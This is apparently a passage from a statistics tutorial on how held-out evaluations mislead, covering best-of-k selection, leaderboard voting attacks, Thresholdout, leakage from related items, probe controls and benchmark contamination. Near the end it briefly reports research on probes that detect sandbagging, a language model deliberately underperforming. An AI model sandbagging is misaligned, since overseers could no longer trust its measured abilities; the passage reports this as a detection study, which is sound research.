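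The check might also have missed the artificial signatures in the cancer data. If the normalisation used the cancer types, shuffling them beforehand would have produced new signatures and high scores. If it used only the batches, and some batches contained mostly one type of cancer, shuffling would have broken that link and the scores would have been near chance. A more direct test is to train a classifier only on microbes that had no reads in any sample. Their raw columns are all zeros, so any accuracy above chance on the normalised columns must come from the processing.

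## Choosing among models on the same held-out data

A held-out set can mislead even when nothing has leaked into the pipeline. If the botanist fits many classifiers and reports the one with the highest held-out score, the choice depends on the held-out labels, so the reported score tends to be too high. The effect is usually modest if the botanist fixes the list of classifiers before seeing any scores, but it can be very large if earlier scores influence later classifiers.

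### The best of k useless classifiers

Suppose the botanist has k classifiers trained on coin-flip labels and scores them all on the same n held-out leaves. Each has a true accuracy of one half, and its held-out accuracy varies around that by chance. If the botanist fixed all k classifiers before scoring any of them, then

expected score of the best one ≤ 0.5 + √(ln k / 2n)

To derive this, let Dᵢ be the amount by which the held-out accuracy of classifier i exceeds one half. For any positive number λ,

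e^(λ × E[largest D]) ≤ E[e^(λ × largest D)] ≤ Σ E[e^(λDᵢ)] ≤ k × e^(λ²/8n)

The first step holds because the exponential of an average is never more than the average of the exponentials. The second replaces the largest of k positive terms with their sum. The third uses Hoeffding's lemma. Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives E[largest D] ≤ (ln k)/λ + λ/8n. The right-hand side is smallest when λ = √(8n ln k), where it equals √(ln k / 2n).

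With 1,000 classifiers and 1,000 leaves, the bound on the best classifier's average accuracy is 55.9%. If the classifiers make independent mistakes, the best one averages about 55.1%. A classifier needs only 527 correct answers out of 1,000 to pass a test at the 5% level, so the best of 1,000 useless classifiers will almost certainly pass.

The bound grows slowly with k. Trying a million classifiers instead of a thousand raises it only to 58.3%. It shrinks faster as n grows. With 100,000 held-out leaves, the best of 1,000 classifiers would average less than 50.6%.

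### Picking the best layer of a language model

Researchers who train probes on language models often choose among layers using the same held-out data on which they report results. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained linear probes on four language models to distinguish correct from incorrect answers to medical exam questions. They tested the probes on questions in four styles: textbook prose, patients' everyday language, clinical notes and internet slang. For each model and style, they scored a probe from every second layer on the test set and reported the highest AUC.

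When the probes were retrained on shuffled labels as a control, the AUC averaged over all layers was 0.488, close to chance. But the best layer's AUC averaged about 0.56 across the 16 combinations of model and style, and reached 0.622 in one of them.

Mishra and colleagues emphasise the average score over layers on shuffled labels, which is 0.488. But their scores on real labels come from the best layer, so the best layer on shuffled labels is the fairer comparison. For textbook questions, the best layers averaged 0.775 with real labels and 0.539 with shuffled ones. The probes clearly detect something, but the margin is 0.24 rather than the 0.29 obtained from the average over layers.

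The effect is about as large as one would expect. The textbook test set had 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers, so the AUC of random scores has a standard deviation of about 0.04. The best of 15 independent probes would have an average AUC of 0.57. The real layers aren't independent, so the effect should be slightly smaller.

Choosing layers on the test set also affected one of the main findings, the drop in the probes' AUC when the style changes. The average drop from textbook prose to the other styles was 0.095 when each style had its own best layer, and 0.160 when Mishra and colleagues chose one layer per model using only the textbook questions. Some of this difference may be real, because different layers may suit different styles. But someone using a probe on a new style without labelled examples couldn't choose the best layer for it, and should expect the larger drop.

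### Voting with lucky guesses

The bound no longer applies if the botanist uses earlier scores to build a new classifier. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how badly this can go in machine learning competitions. On platforms such as Kaggle, competitors receive test items without their labels, submit predictions and see a score for each submission. A competitor can get a high score without looking at the items at all:

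1. Submit k lists of random labels and note their scores.
2. Keep the lists that scored at least 50%.
3. For each item, submit the label that the majority of the kept lists give it.

Suppose there are 1,000 test items and 1,000 random lists of labels. About 500 lists score at least 50%, and these match about 513 of the 1,000 test labels on average, so each has a 51.3% chance of being right about any given item. When these 500 lists vote on an item, correct votes outnumber wrong ones by about 13 on average, with a standard deviation of 22, so the majority is right about 71% of the time.

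| Random lists | Expected score of the best list | Expected score of the majority vote | True accuracy of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 52% | 50% |
| 100 | 54% | 57% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 71% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 56% | 96% | 50% |

Voting gains more than picking the best list because it combines the luck of about half the lists instead of using the luck of only one. The lead of correct votes over wrong ones grows in proportion to the number of votes, but its random variation grows only with the square root of that number. The gain from voting therefore grows roughly as √(k/n) until the score approaches 100%, while the gain from picking the best list grows roughly as √(ln k / n).

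We can also see this from the earlier bound. The final vote depends on which of the k lists scored at least 50%, so the competitor is in effect choosing from 2ᵏ classifiers, one for each possible combination. Since ln 2ᵏ is about 0.69k, the bound now grows as √(k/n).

Blum and Hardt tested the method on 12,000 coin-flip labels, of which the leaderboard used 4,000. The voted submission scored well above chance on those 4,000 but stayed close to 50% on the other 8,000. Kaggle's rounding of scores to five decimal places didn't prevent this. Rounding would have to be coarser than about 1/√n, or 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 labels, to be sure of stopping the method.

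### Ten thousand random features

Ordinary feature selection can have the same effect as submitting random guesses. Dwork and colleagues simulated an analyst who has 10,000 training items and 10,000 held-out items, each with 10,000 random features and a coin-flip label. The analyst calculates each feature's correlation with the label on the training set and again on the held-out set. A feature passes if both correlations have the same sign and are at least one standard deviation from zero. Of the features that pass, the analyst keeps the 500 with the strongest training correlations and predicts the label from their vote.

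The resulting classifier was about 63% accurate on both the training set and the held-out set, but only 50% accurate on fresh data. The analyst would see no sign of overfitting from comparing training and held-out accuracy.

A short calculation gives the same number. A random feature passes the check about 5% of the time, so about 500 of the 10,000 pass. Their correlation with the held-out labels averages about 0.015. The sum of these 500 features is shifted toward the correct label by 0.34 standard deviations on average, so it predicts the label correctly 63% of the time.

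The analyst never fitted a classifier to the held-out set, but made the mistake of using it both to confirm patterns found elsewhere and to compute the final score.

### Thresholdout and its budget

One solution is to collect fresh held-out data after every decision, but that is expensive. Dwork and colleagues propose an algorithm called Thresholdout, which stands between the analyst and the held-out set. The analyst can examine the training set freely, but has to ask Thresholdout about anything else:

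1. The analyst asks for an average, such as a classifier's accuracy.
2. Thresholdout calculates it on both the training set and the held-out set.
3. If the two values differ by less than a threshold, it returns the training value. It adds some random noise to the threshold first.
4. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out value with noise added and deducts one from a budget.
5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

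If the analyst asks about a lookup table that is 100% accurate on the training set and 50% accurate on the held-out set, Thresholdout returns about 50% and reduces the budget by one. If the analyst asks about a simple classifier that is 61% accurate on the training set and 60% accurate on the held-out set, Thresholdout returns 61% and leaves the budget unchanged.

In the first case, the noise hides the influence of individual items. In the second, the analyst learns almost nothing about the held-out set except that the two values are close. The proof relies on differential privacy, which means that changing any one item in the data would barely change the distribution of a randomised algorithm's output. The analyst can therefore barely detect individual items, and so can't fit a classifier to them.

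The number of questions the analyst can ask grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as few of them count against the budget. The budget can grow almost as fast as the square of that size.

In the simulation with random features, Thresholdout prevented overfitting to the held-out set. The accuracy it reported could still be wrong by up to 0.04, the threshold in that experiment, because it returns the training accuracy whenever the training and held-out accuracies differ by less than the threshold. In a second simulation, where 20 of the features had a weak real link to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier with Thresholdout.

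However, the mathematical guarantee doesn't cover these simulations, because Dwork and colleagues used a lower threshold and less noise than the proof requires. They note that the proof's values are not meant for direct use. According to their formula, answering 10,000 questions to within 0.1 with 95% confidence would take about two million held-out items for each unit of budget. The simulations suggest that Thresholdout works with far less data, but they test only one kind of analyst.

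### Answering only yes or no

*The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018) describes a method that gives the analyst even less information. Suppose a colleague keeps 1,000 held-out labels and tells the botanist only whether each classifier reaches 60% accuracy. As long as every answer is no, the botanist learns nothing about the labels that would help build the next classifier, because the botanist could have written the same sequence of classifiers in advance by assuming that every answer would be no.

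The calculation for a fixed list therefore applies up to the first yes. By Hoeffding's inequality, a useless classifier reaches 60% accuracy on 1,000 items with probability at most e⁻²⁰, or about two in a billion. The probability of at least one false yes in a million attempts is therefore at most about 0.2%.

This works only if yes answers are rare and the botanist stops after a few of them. In the voting method, the question is whether a list scored at least 50%, and the answer is yes half the time. A thousand such answers can reveal a lot about the labels.

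Blum and Hardt's own solution, the Ladder, applies a similar idea to leaderboards. It shows competitors a new score only if that score beats their previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. Random guesses rarely clear that margin, so competitors learn little from them. When Blum and Hardt adapted the voting method to attack the Ladder, the reported score stayed within the range expected for the best of k random guesses.

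The Ladder has weaknesses too. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) notes that a competitor with unlimited accounts could use a new one for each submission and see every score. It also calculates that guaranteeing an error below 0.01 would take about a million test items, though the Ladder may do better in practice. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack that works with shuffled labels. The attacker submits models with one feature each, keeps the feature that caused the last improvement, and repeats this to add another. After ten rounds, all ten features match the leaderboard's labels by chance.

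### Nested cross-validation

Most researchers use held-out data more modestly, for example to choose how strongly to regularise a classifier. They often compare settings by cross-validation, but the best score is too high for the same reason as any best-of-k score. If the botanist tries 20 settings on 100 leaves with coin-flip labels, and the scores behave like independent held-out scores, the best score will average about 59%. Different settings often give similar predictions, which reduces this effect.

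Nested cross-validation separates the choice from the final score:

1. Divide the 100 leaves into five outer folds and set one aside.
2. Run a complete cross-validation on the other 80 leaves for each of the 20 settings, and choose the best setting.
3. Fit a classifier with that setting to all 80 leaves and score it on the 20 leaves set aside.
4. Repeat this for the other four outer folds and average the scores.

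The botanist chooses the setting for each outer fold without using that fold's labels, so the average returns to about 50% on coin-flip labels. With five inner folds, this takes 505 fits instead of 100. The chosen setting may differ between outer folds, just as the selected features may. To get a final classifier, the botanist runs the same procedure once more on all 100 leaves.

Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, distinguish two problems. The reported score is too high, and noise in the cross-validated scores can lead researchers to choose a worse setting. Nested cross-validation corrects the first problem but only reveals the second. They found that the effects of overfitting to this noise were often as large as the differences between learning algorithms, so a study that tunes its algorithms badly,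 or tunes one more than another, may rank them in the wrong order.

Cawley and Talbot argue that low variance in the scores matters at least as much as low bias when choosing a setting. If every setting's score is too low by the same three points, the best setting still scores highest, but if each score is off by a different random amount, a worse setting may score highest by chance.

The term "cross-validation" can cause confusion. Neunhoeffer and Sternberg (2018), in *How Cross-Validation Can Go Wrong and What to Do About It*, found 42 articles in three leading political science journals that used the term. In 17 of them it meant a way to tune a model, and in 11 it meant a way to estimate the true error. Neunhoeffer and Sternberg warn against using one round of cross-validation for both purposes.

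Neunhoeffer and Sternberg's main example is a 2016 study by Muchlinski and colleagues, which reported that a random forest (a classifier built from many decision trees) was much better than logistic regression at predicting civil wars. Neunhoeffer and Sternberg repeated the analysis, training on data up to 1989 and testing on later data. The forest's area under the precision-recall curve was 0.43 by the original method but only 0.07 on the test data. Like average precision, this measure has a chance level equal to the base rate.

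Tuning can't explain most of this drop. The score of 0.43 came from the model's own training data, so it mainly reflects ordinary overfitting. Neunhoeffer and Sternberg also found that the original study's supposed predictions for new data were random draws from its predictions for old data. They discovered this only by reading the code alongside the paper.

### Did researchers overfit ImageNet?

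For years, researchers compared image classifiers on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images and based new models on the classifiers that scored well. The argument so far suggests that this reuse should have inflated the scores. To check, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for both benchmarks in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They followed the original procedures as closely as possible, using the same image sources and similar instructions for the people who checked the labels.

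Every model's accuracy fell on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Chance can't explain this, since with 10,000 images in the new ImageNet test set, the 95% confidence intervals extended at most one point either way.

Roth cites the ImageNet drop as evidence that repeated use of the test set inflated the original scores. Recht and colleagues concluded instead that the new images were slightly harder to classify. Their data can be used to test the two explanations in several ways.

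Later models lost less accuracy on the new test sets than earlier ones did. If researchers had overfitted the old test sets, later models should have lost more, because they came after more rounds of selection. Each additional point of accuracy on the old test set went with about 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10. The best CIFAR-10 model lost 2.9 points, while a much simpler method based on random features lost 12.5. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

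The drop is also too large to come from simply picking the best-scoring model. The original ImageNet scores come from 50,000 images, so by the bound for a fixed list, even the best of a million models would gain at most 1.2 points from luck. Adaptive choices could in principle produce a larger gain, as the voting method shows, but only by combining a lot of information from past scores.

The third test is whether the difficulty of the images could change accuracy by this much. Recht and colleagues asked at least ten online workers about each image and recorded the share who agreed that it showed the given class. They then built three ImageNet test sets from the same pool of images:

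| How they chose the images | Average share of workers who agreed | Change in average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original test set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 0.7 agreement | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest agreement in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The models did better on the third set than on the original test images, although nobody had used the new images to choose a model. Small differences in how people select images can therefore change accuracy by 14 points. This doesn't prove that such differences caused the drop on the first set. The workers' agreement was slightly higher for that set than the 0.71 for the original images, so if agreement measured difficulty perfectly, the first set should have been no harder.

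Overall, the evidence favours Recht and colleagues' explanation over Roth's. But they acknowledge that reusing the test set could have made every model lose roughly the same number of points, which comparing earlier and later models would not reveal. Ruling this out would require a second test set drawn from exactly the same source as the first.

Kaggle competitions divide the test items into two parts, one for the public leaderboard and one used only once, for the final ranking. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) compared scores on the two parts in over a hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. This makes a large hidden effect on ImageNet less likely, though it doesn't test ImageNet directly.

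### Why real competitors overfit so little

One possible reason is that competitors behave as if they were using the Ladder. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who look only at whether a new model clearly beats their previous best learn little from the rest of the scores.

Real models also tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces how much choosing the best one inflates its score. Recht and colleagues found that the CIFAR-10 networks shared many errors. Suppose that, for any two models, exactly one is right on only 4% of the 10,000 test images. If the models are equally good, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.2 points, and choosing the best of 1,000 such models would add about half a point by chance. With random guesses, exactly one of the two is right on half of the images, and choosing the best of 1,000 would add 1.6 points.

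Large test sets and similar models protect these benchmarks from overfitting, so the results don't carry over to a study with 100 prompts and a wide choice of layers, settings and features.

### Publishing the best of several versions

A developer can also overfit a benchmark by testing several versions of a model and publishing only the highest score. Suppose a company tests 20 versions on 200 questions, and each has a true accuracy of 70%. If, for any two versions, one is right and the other wrong on 20% of the questions, the best score will average about 74%. A competitor that tested only one version of an equally good model would appear about four points behind on average.

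Roth measured a simple form of this by retraining random forests with different random seeds, which changes the trees but not the method. Reporting the best of five seeds instead of the average raised AUC by 0.012, and reporting the best of 100 raised it by 0.026. Logistic regression gives the same classifier for every seed, so picking the best seed did not raise its AUC.

The effect of choosing seeds nearly disappears with enough data. Picking the best of ten seeds raised AUC by 0.137 on data sets cut to 50 rows, but by only 0.005 with 10,000 rows. But the increase from picking the best of ten configurations on the test set, which Roth found to average 0.040, was almost the same with 10,000 rows. Roth attributes the increase that remains in large data sets to real differences between the algorithms. The comparison was with a configuration picked at random, so part of the increase is a real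 improvement.

Readers can't tell from the published score alone how much of a lead is luck, because that depends on how many versions the developer tested and how much they differed. Developers can avoid the problem by choosing a version on one set of questions and publishing its score on another.

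## Related items and confounds shared by training and test data

Suppose the botanist photographs each of 50 leaves twice and flips one coin per leaf, so both photographs of a leaf get the same random label. Nothing in a photograph can predict the coin flip for a new leaf. But a nearest-neighbour classifier will get most held-out photographs right by copying the label from the other photograph of the same leaf.

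### Duplicates

In five-fold cross-validation, each classifier trains on 80 of the 99 photographs other than the one it is scoring. The matching photograph is among those 80 with probability 80/99, or 81%, and the classifier then copies the correct label. Otherwise it copies the label of an unrelated leaf, which is right half the time. If r is the share of held-out items that the classifier can match to a relative in the training set, then

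expected accuracy = r + (1 − r)/2

| Method | Share with a match in training | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 100% | 100% |
| Five random folds | 81% | 90% |
| One random held-out set of 30 | 71% | 85% |
| Folds that keep both photographs together | 0% | 50% |

Larger training sets make the problem worse because they contain more of the matches. Related items can cause it even if they aren't near-copies. Suppose we collect ten leaves from each of ten trees and flip one coin per tree to label all its leaves. Almost every held-out leaf will have other leaves from the same tree in the training set. A classifier that recognises the tree only 40% of the time, and otherwise guesses the label, still gets 70% of the labels right.

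The high scores are accurate estimates for new photographs of the same 50 leaves, but not for photographs of other leaves. A classifier trained on all 100 photographs would always have a match for a third photograph of one of the 50 leaves, and would label it correctly.

*The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography* (Kilgallen, Pearlmutter and Siskind, 2025) reports this mistake in studies that use EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. A popular data set contains recordings from ten people who each saw 72 images from six categories, with 72 repetitions of each image. Kilgallen and colleagues checked 19 papers and found that 18 used responses to the same images to both train and test classifiers.

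To measure how much models gained from recognising images, Kilgallen and colleagues scored each trained model on new responses to images used in training and on responses to new images. They estimate that the published accuracies were 4.46% to 7.42% too high. The overestimates were largest for the most accurate models, so part of those models' apparent lead came from recognising images. The researchers also sorted the images into meaningless categories, and the models could still predict these from new responses to the same images. They point out that the same method could support claims of extrasensory perception.

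### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, use random group labels to measure how much a probe can memorise. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, which assigns each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or adverb. A probe trained on a language model's activations may tag words accurately because the activations encode grammar, or because the probe has learned a list of words and their usual tags.

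The control task assigns a random tag to each distinct word and uses it for every occurrence of that word. If "river" gets the adverb tag, it has that tag in every sentence. New sentences mostly reuse old words, so a probe can do well on held-out text by memorising each word's tag. The highest possible accuracy is the share of held-out words that also occur in the training text, plus chance accuracy on the rest.

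Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang measured it for probes on ELMo, an early language model:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer raises accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and by more than 21 on the random one, so it mostly adds capacity to memorise. Dropout, the most popular way to regularise such probes, did not reliably improve selectivity, which is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the random one.

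Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself.

Accuracy on the control task depends on the activations as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) makes this objection after its own prompt-based probe got 74.48% on random tags. That score would have made the probe the least selective in the comparison and contradicted the paper's other results. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible model just memorises each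 word's tag.

Selectivity is still useful for comparing two probes on the same activations. But a selectivity of 26 doesn't mean that 26 points of the accuracy come from grammar, because a probe can also tag many words in real text correctly by memorising each word's usual tag.

### The EEG block-design dispute

Items can also be related because they were recorded close together in time. EEG signals drift slowly, so two recordings made a few seconds apart tend to be similar whatever the person is looking at.

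Spampinato and colleagues showed six people 2,000 images, 50 from each of 40 classes, and trained a classifier to identify an image's class from the viewer's EEG. It was right 82.9% of the time, compared with 2.5% by chance. But they showed all 50 images of a class in a single 25-second block, and each test recording came from the same block as many training recordings. The classifier could therefore have recognised the block instead of the image.

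Li, Johansen and colleagues tested this in several ways in *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments*. On the original data, accuracy fell to chance when they trained classifiers on five people and tested them on the sixth. This alone is weak evidence because brain signals differ between people, so they made new recordings, including several runs with the same person. After they filtered out slow signals, classifiers trained on one run scored at chance on another. When they showed the images in random order, every classifier scored at chance.

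They then took the random-order recordings and gave every image in a block the same arbitrary label. Accuracy rose far above chance and was nearly perfect without the filter. This is the same experiment as flipping one coin per tree, with blocks instead of trees.

Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues (2020), in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification*, concede that the original analysis used unfiltered data by mistake and that drift inflated its accuracy. With filtering, their best model was still right about 50% of the time. They argue that drift contributed little to this, based on two tests:

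- The original sessions had a ten-second blank screen between blocks. A classifier that recognises time should assign these recordings to the class just before or just after. Four models did so 3.8% to 9.1% of the time, where chance is 5%.
- On their own random-order recordings with arbitrary block labels, accuracy was at most 11.4% in the main test, where chance is 2.5%. It reached 19.6% when they trained a separate classifier for each person, as Li and colleagues had done. Li's own recordings had given 53.3%.

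Palazzo and colleagues attribute the difference to Li's sessions, which lasted over 23 minutes without reported breaks, compared with about four minutes in the original study.

These results suggest that drift was weaker in the original recordings than in Li's, but they don't show that the remaining 50% comes from the images. Palazzo and colleagues kept the original split, so the training and test recordings still shared blocks. Filtering removes only slow differences between blocks, and the blank-screen test assumes that whatever identifies a block continues after the images stop.

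Their own random-order recordings weaken their case more. With the correct class labels, their models were right 2.1% to 3.0% of the time, no better than chance. They argue that random order suppresses the brain's response to the images. That is possible, but neither paper reports a classifier that identifies the images in blocks it was not trained on, so the simpler explanation is still that the models recognize the blocks.

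The dispute has continued. Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues argue in *Confounds in the Data* that a newer model from the same group doesn't fix the problem. Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues (2024) reject a further critical evaluation as ineffective and unfair in *Rebuttal to "Comments on 'Decoding Brain Representations by Multimodal Learning'"*.

A classifier's mistakes can also reveal that it is relying on when the data were recorded. *Handwriting decoding as a challenging motor task for EEG Foundation Models* (2026) describes a data set in which people wrote each letter of the alphabet in its own block. The classifier often confused adjacent letters, such as f and g, even when their shapes were not especially similar. If people wrote the letters in alphabetical order, adjacent letters were also recorded close together in time.

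### Splitting by group or by time

To avoid these problems, researchers have to decide what will be new when someone uses the classifier, such as a new leaf, tree or person. They divide those units among the folds, keeping all the items from one unit together. Baygin and colleagues distinguish ordinary leave-one-out from leave-one-subject-out, which holds out everything from one person. The two are the same only if each person contributes a single recording.

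Repeating a random split only gives a more stable estimate of the wrong quantity. The number of groups also limits the precision of the score. Baygin and colleagues give the example of 600 EEG segments from 30 people, which are only 30 independent units if the classifier is meant for new people. With coin-flip labels, the standard error would be 2 percentage points for 600 independent items, but it is 9 percentage points for 30.

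Some data can't be split properly. If each class was recorded in only one block per person, holding out a block removes that class from the person's training data. To avoid this, the experimenter has to record several blocks per class, preferably in different orders.

If a classifier will be used to predict the future, researchers should train it on earlier data and test it on later data. Leaving a time gap between the training and test data helps if neighbouring items resemble each other. Random splits can still suit other purposes, such as filling in missing values within a recording.

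The effect of a bad split varies and can be hard to measure. Shulman (2026), in *Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics*, trained networks to predict the movement of a small drone from short windows of flight data. He then replaced a quarter of the training windows with windows from the 26 test flights. The average error in the drone's predicted position one second ahead fell by 12.1%, from 0.299 to 0.262 metres. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference just included zero, so the result failed the test Shulman had specified in advance. The errors at half a second and two seconds also fell, and those intervals excluded zero.

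The right unit to hold out may be larger than a person or a recording. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, trained probes to predict language learners' proficiency from their essays, using nine collections in seven languages. Agreement with the official levels, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, averaged 0.587 on held-out essays from the same collections but 0.379 when they held out a whole collection. The probes' lead over a simple baseline using text, sentence and word length shrank from 0.141 to 0.043. Each collection had its own topics and mix of levels, so a probe could do well by recognising the collection.

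### Why shuffling individual labels misses the problem

Shuffling the labels one item at a time hides related items from a permutation test. In the example with 50 leaves, the two photographs of a leaf usually end up with unrelated labels, so the score falls to about 50%:

| Folds | Original labels, one flip per leaf | Labels shuffled by photograph | Labels shuffled by leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 90% | about 50% | about 90% |
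| Both photographs together | 50% | about 50% | about 50% |

With random folds and labels shuffled by photograph, the permutation test compares the original score of 90% with shuffled scores near 50% and gives a very small p-value. This correctly rejects the hypothesis that the labels were assigned to each photograph separately, because they depend on the leaf. But the botanist wants to know whether the labels are related to what leaves look like. To test that, the botanist has to shuffle the labels between leaves, keeping the same label on both photographs of a leaf. The shuffled scores are then also about 90%, so the original score is not evidence of such a relationship.

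Shuffling whole groups leaves fewer possible arrangements. Ten trees, five with each label, allow 252 arrangements. Swapping the two labels throughout usually gives the same accuracy, so the p-value can't be below 2/252, or 0.8%. With six trees, three with each label, it can't be below 2/20, or 10%.

When recordings made over time have no clear groups, one option is a circular shift, which moves the whole label sequence along by some number of steps and wraps the end to the beginning. Neighbouring items then mostly keep neighbouring labels. *Eccentricity Confound in EEG-based Visual Attention Decoding* (2026) uses this method to test whether EEG recordings match the videos people were watching. The shifts have to be large enough to break the real match.

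### Probes on a network with random weights

A held-out score can also be correct but wrongly explained. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found "responses" in the salmon's brain because the analysis did not correct for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result for BERT, a language model often used in research. An untrained BERT with random weights processed 300 sentences from film reviews. In cross-validation, a simple probe on its activations told positive from negative reviews with above-chance accuracy.

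This doesn't require any leakage or related items. A random network still gives each word its own vector. If we ignore the later layers and average the vectors e₁, …, e_T of a sentence's T words, a linear probe with weights w calculates

score = (1/T) × (w·e₁ + w·e₂ + … + w·e_T)

Each word adds a fixed amount to the score, so the probe can learn a negative value for "boring" and a positive one for "wonderful". The probe is then a word-counting classifier that would also work on new reviews. BERT's random layers distort these vectors but evidently preserve some of the information in them.

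Shuffling the labels would bring the score down to chance, because the words in a review really are related to the label. The mistake would be to conclude that the network had learned about sentiment. To check that, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares the trained network with 100 copies that have new random weights:

- **Sentiment:** Every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin on 1,000 sentences, but none was significantly better than the random networks.
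- **Parts of speech:** Only the middle layers beat the random networks.
- **Locations of places:** The final layers of the small language model Pythia-160M beat copies that kept its learned word vectors but had random weights elsewhere. Much of the geographical information was already in the word vectors.

Shuffled labels, control tasks and random weights therefore test different explanations of a high score:

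| Control | What it removes | What a clearly higher real score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Any link between inputs and labels | The activations contain information about the labels |
| Control task | The link between labels and grammar, but not word identity | The probe does more than memorise arbitrary word labels |
| Random weights | What the network learned in training | Training made the information easier for the probe to read |

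A layer may still contain the information even if a probe does no better on it than on the random networks. The comparison measures only what training added beyond what a probe could already read from the input.

### Probes that detect the task format

A confound can also explain a perfect score. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, gave the language model Qwen3-14B 750 questions from three benchmarks, one meant to test deductive reasoning, one inductive and one abductive (finding the best explanation). A linear probe on layer 32 identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy in cross-validation. But each kind came from a single benchmark, so the probe could have recognised the benchmark's style instead. Since new questions from the same benchmarks share that style, neither cross-validation nor a permutation test can distinguish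 the two explanations.

Sahoo and colleagues then used regression to remove from the activations everything predictable from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for chance. They conclude that the whole difference came from the format.

This test can't support that conclusion, because the benchmark and the label are the same variable. Removing the part of the activations that the benchmark predicts leaves the three classes with nearly equal averages, and a linear probe needs those averages to differ. Accuracy would therefore have fallen to about chance even if the model represented the three kinds of reasoning differently. Similarly, if all the oaks came from one wood and all the beeches from another, removing the effect of the wood would also remove every average difference between the species.

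Another of their results looks wrong. They report 33.3% accuracy for a classifier that uses only the number of answer options. But one benchmark has two options per question and the other two have four, so the classifier should always identify the first benchmark and guess between the others, for an accuracy of 67%.

Their steering experiment is more informative because it tests whether the difference in activations affects the model's behaviour. They pushed the activations from one class average towards another and compared the effect with that of 20 random directions. Five of the random directions worked at least as well, giving p = 6/21 = 0.286. This is some evidence against a functional role, though a test with 20 directions could miss a modest effect.

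The original 100% is not evidence for separate representations of reasoning, but the controls don't rule them out. A better design would use several benchmarks for each kind of reasoning and hold out whole benchmarks for testing.

The same issue affects probes meant to detect harmful behaviour. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* studies probes for sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. The AUC was 0.89 when the text could contain signs of sandbagging, such as instructions to underperform, but 0.51 on models trained to sandbag without mentioning it. The probes did detect sandbagging in the first case, but mostly from evidence anyone could read in the text.

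### Test questions in the training data

Language models learn from huge amounts of text, which may include the questions and answers of the benchmarks later used to test them. A model that has memorised the answers resembles the lookup table. If it has memorised a share c of the answers and would get a share a of the others right, its expected score is

c + (1 − c) × a

With a = 60% and c = 30%, the score is 72%. Splitting the benchmark differently doesn't help, because the model may have seen all of it.

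A model trained on benchmark items doesn't always memorise them. *The Contamination Paradox* notes that benchmark scores rise with model size and with the number of copies of the benchmark in the training data. But it cites work by Bordt and colleagues, who found that contamination has little or no effect when models train on very large amounts of data for their size, as leading models commonly do. So finding a benchmark in the training data isn't enough to determine how much it raised the score.

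Ishida and colleagues (2025) propose detecting memorisation by randomising a benchmark's published answers, which limits the score that even a perfect solver can expect. A score clearly above that limit shows that the model has seen the published answers.

Suppose a botanist publishes 1,000 photographs of leaves and flips a coin for each one. The correct answer for each photograph is the species followed by the result of the flip, "heads" or "tails". A model that can identify every species but hasn't had access to the answers gets half of them right on average. It has practically no chance of getting 600 right, so a score that high would be strong evidence that the model had access to the answers.

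The randomisation halves the differences between models that haven't seen the answers. A lead of 10 points in identifying species becomes a lead of 5 points, which takes more questions to detect.

A score below the limit doesn't show that a model is clean. With the coin flips, the expected score becomes

c + (1 − c) × a/2

A model that can identify 60% of the species and has memorised 20% of the answers would score 44%, below the limit of 50%. Its expected score would exceed the limit only if it had memorised more than about 29% of the answers. For a model that can identify every species, any memorisation would push the expected score above the limit.
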